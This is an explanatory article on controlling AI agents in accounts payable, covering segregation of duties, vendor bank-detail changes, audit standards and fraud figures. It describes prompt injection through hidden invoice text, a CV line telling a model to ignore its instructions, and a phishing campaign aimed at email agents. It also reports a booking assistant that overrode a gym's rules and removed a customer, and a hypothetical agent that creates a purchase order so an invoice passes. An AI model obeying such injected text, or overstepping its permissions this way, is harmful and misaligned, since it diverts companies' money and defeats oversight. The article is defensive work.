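# Controls for AI agents in finance and accounting: transaction limits, vendor and bank-detail changes, and separate verification of payments

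## How a company pays its vendors, and what an AI agent can take over

Controls for AI agents in finance are the permissions, limits and checks that let a business use a language model to help pay its bills without giving the model sole control over who is paid, how much, and into which bank account. The payments covered here go from a business to its vendors, the companies that sell it goods and services. Accounts payable is the function that receives, checks and pays vendors' invoices, and it had elaborate controls long before language models existed.

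Software makers now sell agents for this work. *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (Braintree, 2026) says that the new agents in Microsoft's accounting product Business Central can automate accounts payable from end to end, and that finance leaders must decide how much of the work to give them. Braintree sells consulting on that product, so its claim about end-to-end automation deserves some caution. It is right that finance leaders must decide how much to hand over, and to do so they need some knowledge of what the people in accounts payable do.

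### One invoice, from order to bank statement

Suppose a company buys a month of cloud services for $3,800. An engineering manager requests the purchase, and the purchasing department issues a purchase order, a numbered document that lists what the company is ordering, the price and the terms. AccountingCoach's online tutorial *Accounts Payable Process* describes a version of this process in which copies go to the vendor, the requester, the receiving department and accounts payable. The company adds the order to its purchasing records but does not yet record a debt in the ledger, its main book of accounts, because the vendor has delivered nothing.

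When goods arrive, the receiving department counts them and files a receiving report. For a cloud service, the engineering manager instead confirms in the purchasing system that the service ran for the month. Many bills have less documentation than this. Companies don't issue a purchase order to the electric utility for next month's power, as AccountingCoach points out. Fit Small Business' *Accounts Payable Workflow* suggests checking service and recurring bills against contracts or other approval records. Cloud bills that vary with usage often belong in this group, and checking them depends on the judgement of whoever knows what the company used.

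The invoice comes next, usually by email. Before anyone pays, an accounts payable clerk compares it with the purchase order and the record of receipt, a check called a three-way match. The clerk checks the description, quantity, cost and terms against the order, checks the description and quantity again against the receipt, and checks the invoice's arithmetic. If the order was for $3,800 and the vendor has billed $4,300, the clerk stops and asks why. If everything agrees, the clerk enters the invoice in the ledger as a $3,800 expense and $3,800 owed to the vendor.

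Software can do much of this without a language model. The University of Toledo's internal audit checklist, *Finance and Accounting*, covers whether computer routines match invoices to orders and receipts and approve those that match exactly. The clerk still has to enter the invoice number carefully, because most accounting software uses it to warn of duplicate bills. Vendors also send statements listing unpaid invoices, and a clerk who pays from both the statement and the invoice pays twice.

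A manager then approves the invoice. The Washington State Auditor's Office, which audits that state's local governments, recommends in its *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021) that an organisation keep a list of approvers with a dollar limit for each. For example, a department head might be able to approve a $3,800 invoice, while a $38,000 invoice would go to the finance director. The office also recommends not circulating the list widely, so that a forger cannot easily learn whose approval to fake. Approval changes the invoice's status in the accounting system but does not move any money.

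Someone else in finance releases the payment. The bank receives an instruction to transfer $3,800, and in the ledger both the company's cash and its debt to the vendor fall by that amount. The Washington State Auditor's Office also says a supervisor should compare the report of scheduled payments with the report of payments actually made, to make sure nobody altered anything in between.

The last step is reconciliation, which means comparing the ledger with the bank statement and explaining every difference. The Arizona General Accounting Office's *State of Arizona Accounting Manual* (2015) bars anyone who prepares or approves payment requests from doing this job. Reconciling doesn't change any balance unless it turns up a difference and someone posts a correction. Because it happens after the money has left the account, it can reveal a theft but not prevent it.

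### The file that determines where the money goes

The three-way match doesn't determine which bank account receives the $3,800. The invoice may have an account number printed on it, but the payment system normally takes the number from the vendor master file, the company's list of approved vendors and their bank accounts. Anyone who can edit that file can redirect the company's payments without changing an order, an invoice or an approval.

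This kind of fraud starts when someone asks the organisation to update a vendor's bank account, mailing address or contact details, according to *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2023). Suppose a clerk accepts such a request and replaces the cloud vendor's account number five days before the $3,800 is due. The order and the service are genuine, the invoice is correct, the match succeeds, and the manager approves the right amount for the right vendor, but the money goes to a stranger. Reconciliation may not catch this, since the ledger and the bank statement both show $3,800 leaving on the same day. The first sign of trouble could well be a reminder from the vendor some weeks later. A bank-detail change therefore needs verification separate from the checks on any invoice.

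The file is also hard to keep clean. A large organisation has many vendors whose details change often, so duplicates and dead entries pile up, and a duplicate may lead the organisation to pay a vendor twice. Clay Kniepmann, a forensic accountant interviewed for the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, recommends keeping the list as small as possible and confirming that a vendor is real before adding it.

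### Why no one person does all of it

A clerk who controls every step of paying vendors could create a vendor called, say, Northside Consulting with the clerk's own bank account, then enter, approve and pay a $3,800 invoice from it. Consulting is convenient for this because there are no goods to count. The Minnesota State Auditor's *Phantom Vendors* (2025) lists some signs of such a scheme, including consecutively numbered invoices, which suggest that the vendor has no other customers, and amounts just below the level that requires further approval.

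The standard defence is segregation of duties, which means dividing a transaction so that no one person or system can both start and approve it. In *Segregation of Duties* (2019), the Washington State Auditor's Office separates four kinds of work: authorising a transaction, recording it, having custody of the money or goods, and reconciling the records afterwards. It also assigns the vendor master file to staff outside accounts payable. A clerk who can enter invoices but cannot add vendors is unable to create a false vendor and then pay it. The same division prevents the clerk from replacing a legitimate vendor's bank details with their own.

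Dividing the work does not stop two employees from conspiring; AccountingCoach claims only that theft will then require more than one dishonest person. A company with two people in its accounts office also cannot divide the work among five, so it has to rely on review by somebody independent, such as an owner who looks over every new vendor.

A company enforces much of this division of duties through its accounting software, where each user has a set of permitted actions. Conflicts between permissions can be hard to see there. The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Segregation of Duties* tip sheet gives the example of two roles, one for administering accounts payable and one for updating suppliers. Each role is ordinary on its own, but a user who holds both can set up a fraudulent vendor and approve an invoice for it.

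### Replacing the clerk with an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, such as reading a mailbox or drafting a payment. Unlike systems that only generate text or images, an agent can plan and take actions in other software without a person intervening, according to guidance from a group of national cyber agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) publishes.

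The model only produces text. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as "find purchase order" or "create draft payment". To use one, the model writes the tool's name and the values to fill in, such as the vendor and the amount. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. A permission is the right to perform an action, which the mailbox, ledger or bank grants to the login the tool uses.

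An AI agent's login can permit more than its tools are meant to do. A company might set up a tool for looking up vendors and run it under a login that can also edit them. A fault in the tool, or a second tool sharing the login, could then change a vendor's bank account, even though the first tool is described as only looking up vendors. Finance departments already know this mistake from managing employees' access. The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Finance Duty Segregation Guidelines* (2023) includes a warning about unintentionally letting people modify records they only need to view.

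Permissions differ a good deal in what they put at risk:

| Kind of access | With the $3,800 invoice | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent opens the email and looks up the purchase order | No record changes, though hostile text may reach the model and private data may reach its output |
| Drafting | The agent prepares a payment for someone to approve | A bad proposal waits for a person or a rule to catch it |
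| Changing | The agent enters the invoice in the ledger or edits the vendor's bank account | Later steps rely on a false record until someone corrects it |
| Releasing | The agent instructs the bank to pay | The money leaves, and the company may not get it back |

The ranking is rough. Permission to change a vendor's bank details is arguably as dangerous as permission to release money, because after a wrong change, an honest employee's next routine payment will go to the wrong account. How safe drafting is depends on how carefully the approver checks the draft.

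A company can grant these permissions one at a time, each for a good reason. The agent needs the mailbox to collect invoices and the ledger to record them, and letting it schedule payments at the bank would save the finance team an hour a day. With all three permissions, a single login can receive an invoice, enter it, mark it as approved and pay it. If the ledger access extends to the vendor master file, the same login can also create the vendor. The agent then has the same powers as the phantom-vendor clerk, although nobody chose to combine them. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) identifies this concentration of authority, more than invented figures, as the main financial risk from agents, because access to email, purchasing, the ledger system and payment channels can bring long-standing controls under one identity. The cyber agencies'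 guidance, quoted in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, makes the broader point that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

Having one agent propose and another approve does not restore the separation of duties if both run under the same login. The two agents need separate permissions, and how to divide those permissions is a question for control standards.

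### Three ways a payment goes wrong

Accountants designed segregation of duties largely to keep employees from stealing. An agent has no personal bank account, so the ways it can lose a company's money are somewhat different.

The agent can misread $3,800 as $38,000 on a bad scan, confuse two vendors with similar names, or treat a reminder as a new bill. Clerks make the same mistakes, and the existing checks catch many of them. But if the agent can also edit the purchase order, it can change the order to match its misreading, and the checks will no longer catch the mistake.

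An outsider can also mislead the agent. Some deceptions, such as a forged invoice or an email announcing new bank details, would work equally well on a clerk. Jonathan Marks, a fraud investigator at the accounting firm BDO, told the Journal of Accountancy that criminals now build complete vendor identities, with false tax forms and professional websites generated by AI.

Other deceptions work only on a model. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a document or message so that a model will treat it as an instruction. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the document's contents as one continuous text, with no enforced boundary between them.

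*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The equivalent in accounts payable would be white text at the bottom of a white invoice, telling the reader to update the vendor's bank account before paying. A clerk wouldn't see it, but an agent that extracts the file's text would receive it along with the price.

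David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent that attack completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. But a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind. It is therefore sensible to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow, which could mean a transfer if the agent has access to the bank, but only a bad draft if it just reads invoices and drafts payments. David C passes on a rule from two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model is processing information from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Anyone can email an invoice to a company, so by this rule an agent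 should not be able to release payments while it reads incoming invoices.

An agent can also act beyond its instructions without misreading anything and without an outsider's involvement. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) raised this problem with finance chiefs in October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of models behaving in unintended ways. In August 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to a smaller case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant's user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither step, and the assistant could not reverse the removal.

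Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to clear every overdue invoice by Friday. One invoice, for $3,800, has no purchase order, and the agent has permission to create purchase orders. It creates one that fits the invoice, the three-way match succeeds, and the payment goes out on time. Even if the vendor is genuine, the company has paid a bill that nobody agreed to, and every document in the file is in order. A reviewer would find the problem only by checking who created the purchase order and whether it was older than the invoice.

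## What control standards require when an agent handles transactions

None of the main control standards lists what a payment agent may and may not do. A company has to work that out from a general internal control framework, a 2026 supplement on generative AI, the rules auditors follow, and two computer security requirements. Committees of accountants and engineers wrote these documents largely from professional experience. The documents are a good guide to what an auditor will ask to see, but much weaker evidence about which controls stop a false payment.

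An article from CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California, reports on inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. Some audit firms had used AI to look for anomalies in ledger entries without documenting how they had calibrated it or evaluated its false alarms. That was a deficiency whether or not the AI's output was correct. By the same logic, a company whose agent pays every bill correctly could still do badly in an audit if it has no record of how it knows the payments are correct.

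### COSO's framework and its guidance on AI

The framework that most US public companies use comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint initiative of five accounting and auditing associations. Its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013) has 17 principles, grouped into five components:

| Component | What it means in accounts payable |
|---|---|
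| Control environment | Someone has authority over payments and answers for them |
| Risk assessment | The company works out how a payment could go wrong, including through fraud |
| Control activities | Staff and software carry out the checks, such as the three-way match |
| Information and communication | The people doing the checks have reliable records |
| Monitoring activities | Someone finds out whether the checks still work |

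The framework doesn't depend on any particular technology, so a company that replaces a clerk with an agent still needs all five components.

In February 2026 COSO added guidance on language models and similar systems, titled *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). Three business professors wrote it with one author from the accounting firm EY and one from Meta. It applies to all entities, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), so private companies can use it too. The guidance starts from the premise that a model's output can sound confident and still be wrong, so a company should treat that output as a claim that needs evidence.

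COSO sorts the uses of generative AI into eight "capability types" and names controls for each. An accounts payable agent usually combines several types. Reading an emailed invoice is data extraction, and matching invoices to purchase orders is automated transaction processing and reconciliation. If the agent carries out a chain of steps with little human input, it also falls under workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution.

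For transaction processing and reconciliation, the company should define by role who may post entries to the ledger. Anyone who can configure the agent should not also review its work. The agent may post an entry unattended only when its confidence in the match is above a threshold the company has validated. All other entries go to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide whether to post them. The company should also lock the configuration, require several people to approve any change to it, keep a full audit trail of unattended postings, and periodically redo reconciliations by hand.

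COSO lists "threshold creep", which leads to too much automation, among the risks. Suppose an agent posts matches when it is at least 95% confident, and the queue holds 400 items at the end of a busy month. Somebody will be tempted to lower the threshold to 90%. In COSO's example of a reconciliation agent, such a change requires approval from more than one person, logged evidence, and a sample of later postings to confirm their accuracy.

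Much of the concern with autonomous tasks is about routing. An agent that chooses who handles the next step can undo segregation of duties even if its own permissions are proper. It might send a $38,000 invoice to a department head who can approve only up to $5,000, or ask the clerk who entered an invoice to approve it. The guidance calls for a named steward for each workflow, tests of the routing rules on unusual cases, and approval by several people before the rules change. Users should be able to see why the agent sent an item where it did, and someone should audit the results.

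For data extraction, a person should review any field the model reads with low confidence, and two people should review each new document template before the company relies on it. The company should also record which file each value came from.

These are sensible controls against an agent's mistakes, but confidence thresholds are likely to do little against fraud. A confidence score reflects, at best, how likely it is that the system read or matched something correctly. A cleanly typed forgery with a fraudster's account number is easy to read and may well score higher than a badly scanned genuine invoice. COSO lists prompt injection among the risks and suggests simulated attacks, but it gives no results showing that any of its controls withstands one.

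The guidance also deliberately does not repeat established advice on segregation of duties in accounting systems, though COSO notes that those controls remain necessary. It therefore barely addresses who may edit the vendor master file. A company could carefully document its prompts, thresholds and model versions and still run the agent under a login that can change bank details.

### When the agent becomes part of the audit

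The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires management at public companies, but not private ones, to assess every year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger public companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

PCAOB's *AS 2201* requires the auditor to use the same control framework as management and to work from the top down, starting with the financial statements, then identifying the accounts that could contain a material misstatement, and then choosing which controls to test. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to investors. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material misstatement, the company has a "material weakness" and cannot call its controls effective,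 even if the published figures are correct.

An auditor does not have to test a control if its failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. At a company that pays its vendors $2 billion a year, the audit might never cover an agent that handles only catering and window cleaning. A thief could divert a hundred payments of $3,800 from that company, $380,000 in all, without necessarily causing a material misstatement. Section 404 exists to protect people who rely on the accounts, so a company that wants to protect its cash also needs controls over sums much too small to be material.

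When an agent's work matters to the accounts, the next question is whether management relies on it. Under COSO's working definition, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. If the agent matches invoices to orders and a manager approves them based only on the agent's result, the company is relying on the agent. It should then be able to produce the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control operated. If the agent only suggests matches and an employee redoes them, the company may need less evidence about the agent.

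In that second case, COSO accepts an employee redoing either all of the matches or a sample. If the employee redoes one match in twenty, chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that a single false invoice won't be checked. Sampling can show whether the agent is generally accurate, which is mostly what an auditor wants to know, but it is a poor way to stop a particular payment.

Auditors may also examine the systems around the agent. CalCPA describes changes to the PCAOB's rules on audit evidence that apply to audits of calendar year 2026. Auditors who test a company's controls over electronic information must include any relevant IT general controls, which govern who can use and alter the underlying systems. The PCAOB did not write these changes for AI, but if an auditor depends on information that an agent prepares, it would be natural to ask who can edit the agent's instructions and what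 its login allows it to do.

Some companies may not know that they have AI use to declare. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), a US body affiliated with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), warns of "invisible AI" that comes with ordinary accounting software and influences financial reporting. In October 2026 the AICPA advised auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its reporting, including indirectly through other parts of the business (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026). A finance department should therefore keep a list of its agents that records each one's owner, its purpose and the data it uses.

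Regulators have so far said little about agents that make payments. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, as updated in November 2026, includes a plan for staff guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" (apparently the board's term for advanced AI) in financial reporting affects its audit. The guidance has not yet appeared. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the same subject in December. Its title, given in Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), ends with "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", which doesn't suggest new rules.

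*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), goes into more detail, but it is for audit firms that build AI tools for their own work. One of its examples also applies to companies. In it, an AI tool compares a client's controls with a set of criteria, one control at a time, and overstates how good they are because nobody asked it to look for weaknesses the controls share. Someone who reviews an agent's permissions one at a time can make the same mistake.

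For now, the COSO guidance is probably the best indication of what an auditor will ask about an agent. The accounting firm EisnerAmper expects external auditors to increasingly refer to it when they evaluate controls over AI.

### Two rules from computer security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies follow and many companies borrow from. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access permissions in its systems to support that separation.

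A company could easily neglect the second part with an agent. A written duty such as "Never approve a payment", whether in a policy manual or the agent's own prompt, does not separate duties if the agent's login can approve payments. NIST also advises looking for conflicts across systems, since a ledger login that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with a bank login.

The other rule comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. It requires application logic, never the model, to decide whether an action is allowed. This is meant to protect against prompt injection, because an outsider may have written some of the text the model would base its decision on.

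A company can meet both requirements with a policy gate, ordinary software between the agent and the accounting system that allows or refuses each request. Suppose the agent asks to draft a payment of $3,800 to the cloud vendor. The gate first identifies which agent sent the request and whether it may draft payments. It then looks up the vendor in the master file, checks that the bank details have not changed recently, finds the purchase order, and confirms that someone other than the agent created the order before the invoice arrived. It also compares the amount with the agent's transaction limit, a ceiling on the payments it may start. If every check passes, the gate creates the draft.

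If an invoice falsely states that "the finance director has already approved this", the agent may accept the claim as true, but a gate that checks the accounting system for an approval will find none. An attacker cannot change the gate's rules by writing a persuasive invoice. The rules can still be incomplete or wrong, and experiments are needed to determine how well such gates perform under attack.

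### Who may do what

For accounts payable, these standards suggest roughly the following division. It is an interpretation, since neither COSO nor NIST publishes such a table.

| Action | Agent | Policy gate | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read ledger | Yes | Gives read-only access to the records the task needs | Yes | Yes |
| Flag anomaly | Yes | Puts the flag in a queue the agent cannot clear | Investigates | Reviews some closed flags |
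| Draft reconciliation | Yes | Saves it without posting corrections | Checks each difference | Signs it off |
| Draft invoice entry | Yes | Stops duplicates and invoices without an order or contract | Resolves what the gate stops | Not needed |
| Propose payment | Yes, to existing vendors | Checks vendor, order and transaction limit | Checks the documents | Not needed |
| Create vendor | No | Requires two people | Confirms the vendor is real and enters it | Confirms the entry |
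| Change bank details | No | Requires two people and holds payments until both have acted | Calls the vendor on a number already on file | Confirms the change |
| Approve payment | No | Refuses the proposer, and anyone above their dollar limit | Approves | Also approves large payments |
| Release payment | No | Blocks any payment that differs from its approval | No | Releases |
| Change limits | No | Requires two people | Requests the change | Authorises it |
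| Edit logs | No | Refuses everyone | No | No |

The pair of people can differ from row to row, and in a larger company it should. People who have no part in paying vendors should still be responsible for the vendor master file and the reconciliation. The same separation applies to agents, so the agent that drafts reconciliations should not also propose payments.

The agent must not create vendors. If it were able to, a convincing forged invoice could lead it to create a fake vendor and propose a payment to it in the same run, which would be phantom-vendor fraud even without a dishonest motive. The agent can still save staff time by collecting the tax form and filling in a request for someone else to check. It should not create purchase orders either, as the case of the overdue invoice showed.

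The agent may not change vendor bank details, because none of the later checks on an invoice will catch a wrong account number. Requests to change these details also tend to arrive by email, where the agent has only the sender's word for who they are. The agent can usefully flag an invoice whose account number differs from the one on file, provided it can't change the number on file.

Approval is supposed to add a second judgement, but an agent that misread $3,800 as $38,000 could easily misread it again when reviewing its own proposal. COSO recommends separating AI assistance from authoritative decisions wherever the impact is significant, as it often is when paying a vendor.

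The rule against letting the agent release payments is the most debatable. COSO allows an agent to post some ledger entries unattended, and accounting software has long sent approved payments automatically on a schedule. A company might reasonably automate the release of small, approved payments to established vendors, but conventional software can do that without a language model. Giving the agent access to the bank adds a risk of irreversible loss and saves very little work.

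An agent that can change its own limits effectively has none. It might raise a limit to finish its task, as the gym-booking assistant did with the gym's rules. Editing logs is worse in one respect, because it can hide everything else the agent did. Nobody has a good reason to edit a payment log, since a person who finds a mistake can add a correcting entry and leave the original in place, as accountants do in a ledger.

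### The agent's own login

The quickest way to install an agent is to let it use a clerk's login. It then has every permission the clerk has, including any the clerk has accumulated over the years and forgotten. The log shows the clerk's name beside both the clerk's work and the agent's, so an investigator can't tell which of them entered a false invoice. If the agent misbehaves, the company can't cut off its access without locking out the clerk too.

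Shared logins also defeat the software rule that the proposer and the approver must be different people. Suppose a company installs the same assistant for a clerk and the clerk's manager, and it works under each employee's login. The assistant drafts a payment as the clerk and approves it as the manager. Because the logins belong to two authorised employees, the accounting system accepts the payment, although no person has looked at it.

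An agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and a named employee who is responsible for it. When it acts on someone's request, the log should record both the agent and the person who asked. The person who approves a transaction should sign in separately, through a method the agent cannot use.

Separate agent identities are not enough if one administrator controls them all. For example, one agent might propose payments and a second, with its own login and instructions, might approve them. An administrator who can edit both sets of instructions can tell the first agent to propose a payment to a certain vendor and the second to accept it. The log will show that one identity proposed the payment and another approved it. An outsider who steals the administrator's password can do the same, and an honest administrator can cause the same problem through a careless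 update to a template that both agents share.

COSO calls for separating the ability to configure AI from the authority to approve or review its output, and for having several people approve changes. NIST says that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. In practice, no single person should be able to change the proposing agent, the approving agent and the gate, and the log should be kept in a system that none of their administrators can alter. A supplier's software update can also change an agent's behaviour, so the company should retest the agent before using it again.

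### Firms with three people

A three-person firm can't fill all these positions. It may have an owner, an office manager and a part-time bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper is probably the only one who understands the accounting software. On this view, the permission table is for companies with a finance department, and a small firm either trusts its bookkeeper or does without one.

A small company may have too few people to divide duties fully, but the most important separations need only two. Even for public companies, the PCAOB accepts that a smaller, less complex one might achieve its control objectives differently. For example, the agent drafts the payments, the bookkeeper checks them against the invoices, and the owner releases them at the bank with a login that nobody else has, so neither the agent nor the bookkeeper can send money. When a vendor's bank details change, the bookkeeper calls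 the vendor and the office manager confirms the new number before anyone enters it, so the agent can't redirect a payment.

The owner can review the work when the firm can't separate duties. The bank should send its statements directly to the owner, who reads them before the bookkeeper reconciles them. Amounts alone won't reveal a diverted payment, so the owner should also compare the account number in the bank's record of each payment with a list of vendors' accounts that neither the bookkeeper nor the agent can edit. The owner can also review a monthly report of new vendors and changed bank details, taken directly from the accounting software. With forty payments a month, these checks might take an hour.

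Such a review partly makes up for the missing separation of duties, but it often comes after the money has gone, so it limits how long a fraud can continue more than it prevents the first loss. It also leaves the owner unchecked. The PCAOB regards controls against management override as particularly important at smaller companies, because senior managers there carry out more of the controls themselves. An owner has little reason to steal from a firm they own outright, but a caller posing as a vendor can deceive an owner as easily as a bookkeeper, so the owner's changes to bank details should also need the office manager's confirmation.

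The agent doesn't count as a fourth employee for this purpose. If the bookkeeper sets it up and can edit its instructions, the agent can't independently check the bookkeeper's work. The owner should hold the administrator's password. If the owner can't manage the settings, the firm is better off with an agent that can only read and draft.

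## Fraud reports and surveys: new vendors and changed bank details

An agent that misreads an invoice usually causes one wrong payment, but a wrong account number in the vendor master file diverts every payment to that vendor until somebody notices. A false vendor can keep billing for as long as its invoices pass review. This is the main reason to control new vendors and bank-detail changes more strictly than anything else an agent might handle. Fraud statistics support stricter control, though less directly than the companies quoting them tend to suggest.

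### What the fraud figures count

The figures most relevant to accounts payable come from the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for people who manage companies' cash. AFP (2026) found that 76% of organisations had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. Much of it was business email compromise (BEC), in which a criminal poses as a vendor or executive by email, or takes over a real mailbox, to get a payment sent. A third of the affected organisations reported manipulated payment instructions, and 26% reported invoice fraud. In the previous survey, 45% of respondents cited vendor impersonation, up 11 percentage points, according to Albany CEO's *79% of Organizations Were Victims of Attempted or Actual Payments Fraud Activity* (2025).

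AFP sent its questionnaire to members and prospective members with treasury job titles, and 465 people replied. About 59% of them worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, so the results are weak evidence about a three-person firm. People who had recently dealt with a fraud may also have been more inclined to answer. The survey counts "attempted or actual" fraud together, so a scam email that a clerk deleted is in the same category as a stolen wire transfer.

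AFP writes that BEC affected 74% of organisations, but its chart of attack types covers only organisations that had experienced payments fraud. If the 74% comes from that chart, BEC affected about 56% of all respondents.

Among organisations that experienced fraud, 48% of those with revenue under $1 billion lost money, as did 66% of the larger ones. The smaller organisations recovered less, with 48% of them getting back less than a tenth of their losses, compared with 31% of the larger ones.

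The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (BEC) to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Losses were $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion and 21,442 complaints the year before. Only investment fraud cost more. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, but the figures include only victims who knew about the fraud and reported it. Not all of them were businesses; one of the FBI's examples is a Missouri buyer who received false wiring instructions for a property purchase. The totals don't show how much of the $3.05 billion went to changed vendor accounts.

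The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studies fraud by people against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. A typical fraud went undetected for 12 months. Investigators closed all the cases between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm PBMares. The sample therefore excludes undetected fraud and can't show what share of companies are victims. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of assets, a category that includes false billing. Billing schemes made up 22% of cases in the previous edition, *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

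These sources give very different impressions of who commits fraud. Only 3% of AFP's affected organisations named an insider as a source of fraud, while the ACFE's study covers only cases involving insiders. A treasurer sees scam emails arrive but may not learn about a colleague's fake vendor for a year. Neither source gives a company good reason to ignore the other kind of fraud.

Paper cheques are still the payment method criminals target most often, at 58% of organisations in AFP's survey, and the figures do not show that changed bank details are the most common route. The case for strict control depends more on how the fraud works than on how common it is. One AFP respondent described a scammer who took over a key vendor's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which went through all the normal approval steps. The scammer also asked for a change of bank account, and somebody entered it before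 the treasury department could confirm it.

### A faked video call and a hidden instruction

Early in 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. By the end of the call, the employee had approved 15 transfers worth about $25 million, according to Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*. Eftsure sells payment verification, so it has a commercial interest in the story.

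The employee presumably took seeing and hearing the chief financial officer as confirmation, but the criminals had set up the call as well as sent the request. The employee could have hung up and called the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory. Attacks like this are still fairly unusual. In AFP's survey, 7% of affected organisations reported a deepfake attempt, and about ten times as many reported fraudulent email.

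In October 2026 the email security firm Sublime Security observed false invoices designed to deceive both people and AI agents. The firm's product page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists its report on the campaign under October 26, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives more detail. The visible part of the emails was ordinary invoice fraud. They carried invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company, appeared to come from the recipient's chief executive or co-founder, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers.

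The emails also contained hidden text instructing any agent that read the mailbox to forward the message, with the invoice attached, to an accounts payable address at the same company. The instruction didn't mention paying anyone. But an invoice from the financial controller's mailbox looks much more trustworthy than one from a stranger, and a company might not think much before letting an agent forward email.

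Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any company that lost money or any agent that forwarded the invoice. The campaign is good evidence that criminals have begun writing messages for finance departments' AI agents, but it doesn't show that the method works.

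*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants, which suggests that the October campaign was not an isolated case. Conventional invoice fraud continues on a much larger scale. In August 2026, Microsoft found more than a million emails in one campaign that impersonated executives and told accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000 (Smalley, 2026, *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*).

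It is harder to establish whether a company's own finance agent has already paid a thief, and none of the three sources cited here documents such a loss. Eftsure describes a hypothetical agent that obeys hidden text in an invoice, changes the vendor's account and sends the money. The Journal of Accountancy cites more than $100,000 in losses from simple prompts, but that figure comes from a 2025 report by the security firm Adversa and isn't tied to finance agents. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of any kind of prompt injection as of May.

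The official statistics would be unlikely to reveal a case in which a fraudster deceived an AI agent. The FBI marked 135 of the BEC complaints as AI-related, with losses of $30.3 million. According to the news site PPC Land, the FBI used that label only when the complainant mentioned AI, so the true number is probably higher. The label is also meant for cases in which criminals use AI to write emails or clone voices. AFP's list of fraud sources has no entry for a deceived agent. A company whose agent paid a false invoice would probably appear in both sets of figures as an ordinary victim of BEC.

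### Changing a bank account, step by step

A procedure for bank-detail changes should work even if a fraudulent request completely fools the agent. The agent only opens a change request, which goes into a queue and doesn't alter the vendor master file. The change request shows the old and proposed account numbers, the message it came from and any payments due. At worst, a hidden instruction to "update the account" adds another entry to the queue. Once a change request is open, the policy gate holds payments to that vendor.

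An employee then calls the vendor on a number that was on file before the request arrived. A cloned voice or control of the vendor's mailbox is of little help to a thief here, because the thief would have to answer the vendor's own telephone. Mailbox control matters because 39% of organisations in AFP's survey had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted, and checking the sender's address won't expose those. The employee should ask the vendor to read out the new account number, because a busy person who is asked to confirm it may just say yes.

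Calling to confirm new bank details can easily go wrong, as another AFP respondent's experience shows. Someone posing as a client emailed new details, and accounts payable called the number in that email to confirm them. The payment went to the old account only because the company's system had failed to record the new details properly. When the fraudster complained, the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudulent account couldn't receive wires. Nobody spoke to the real client until after the wire was returned.

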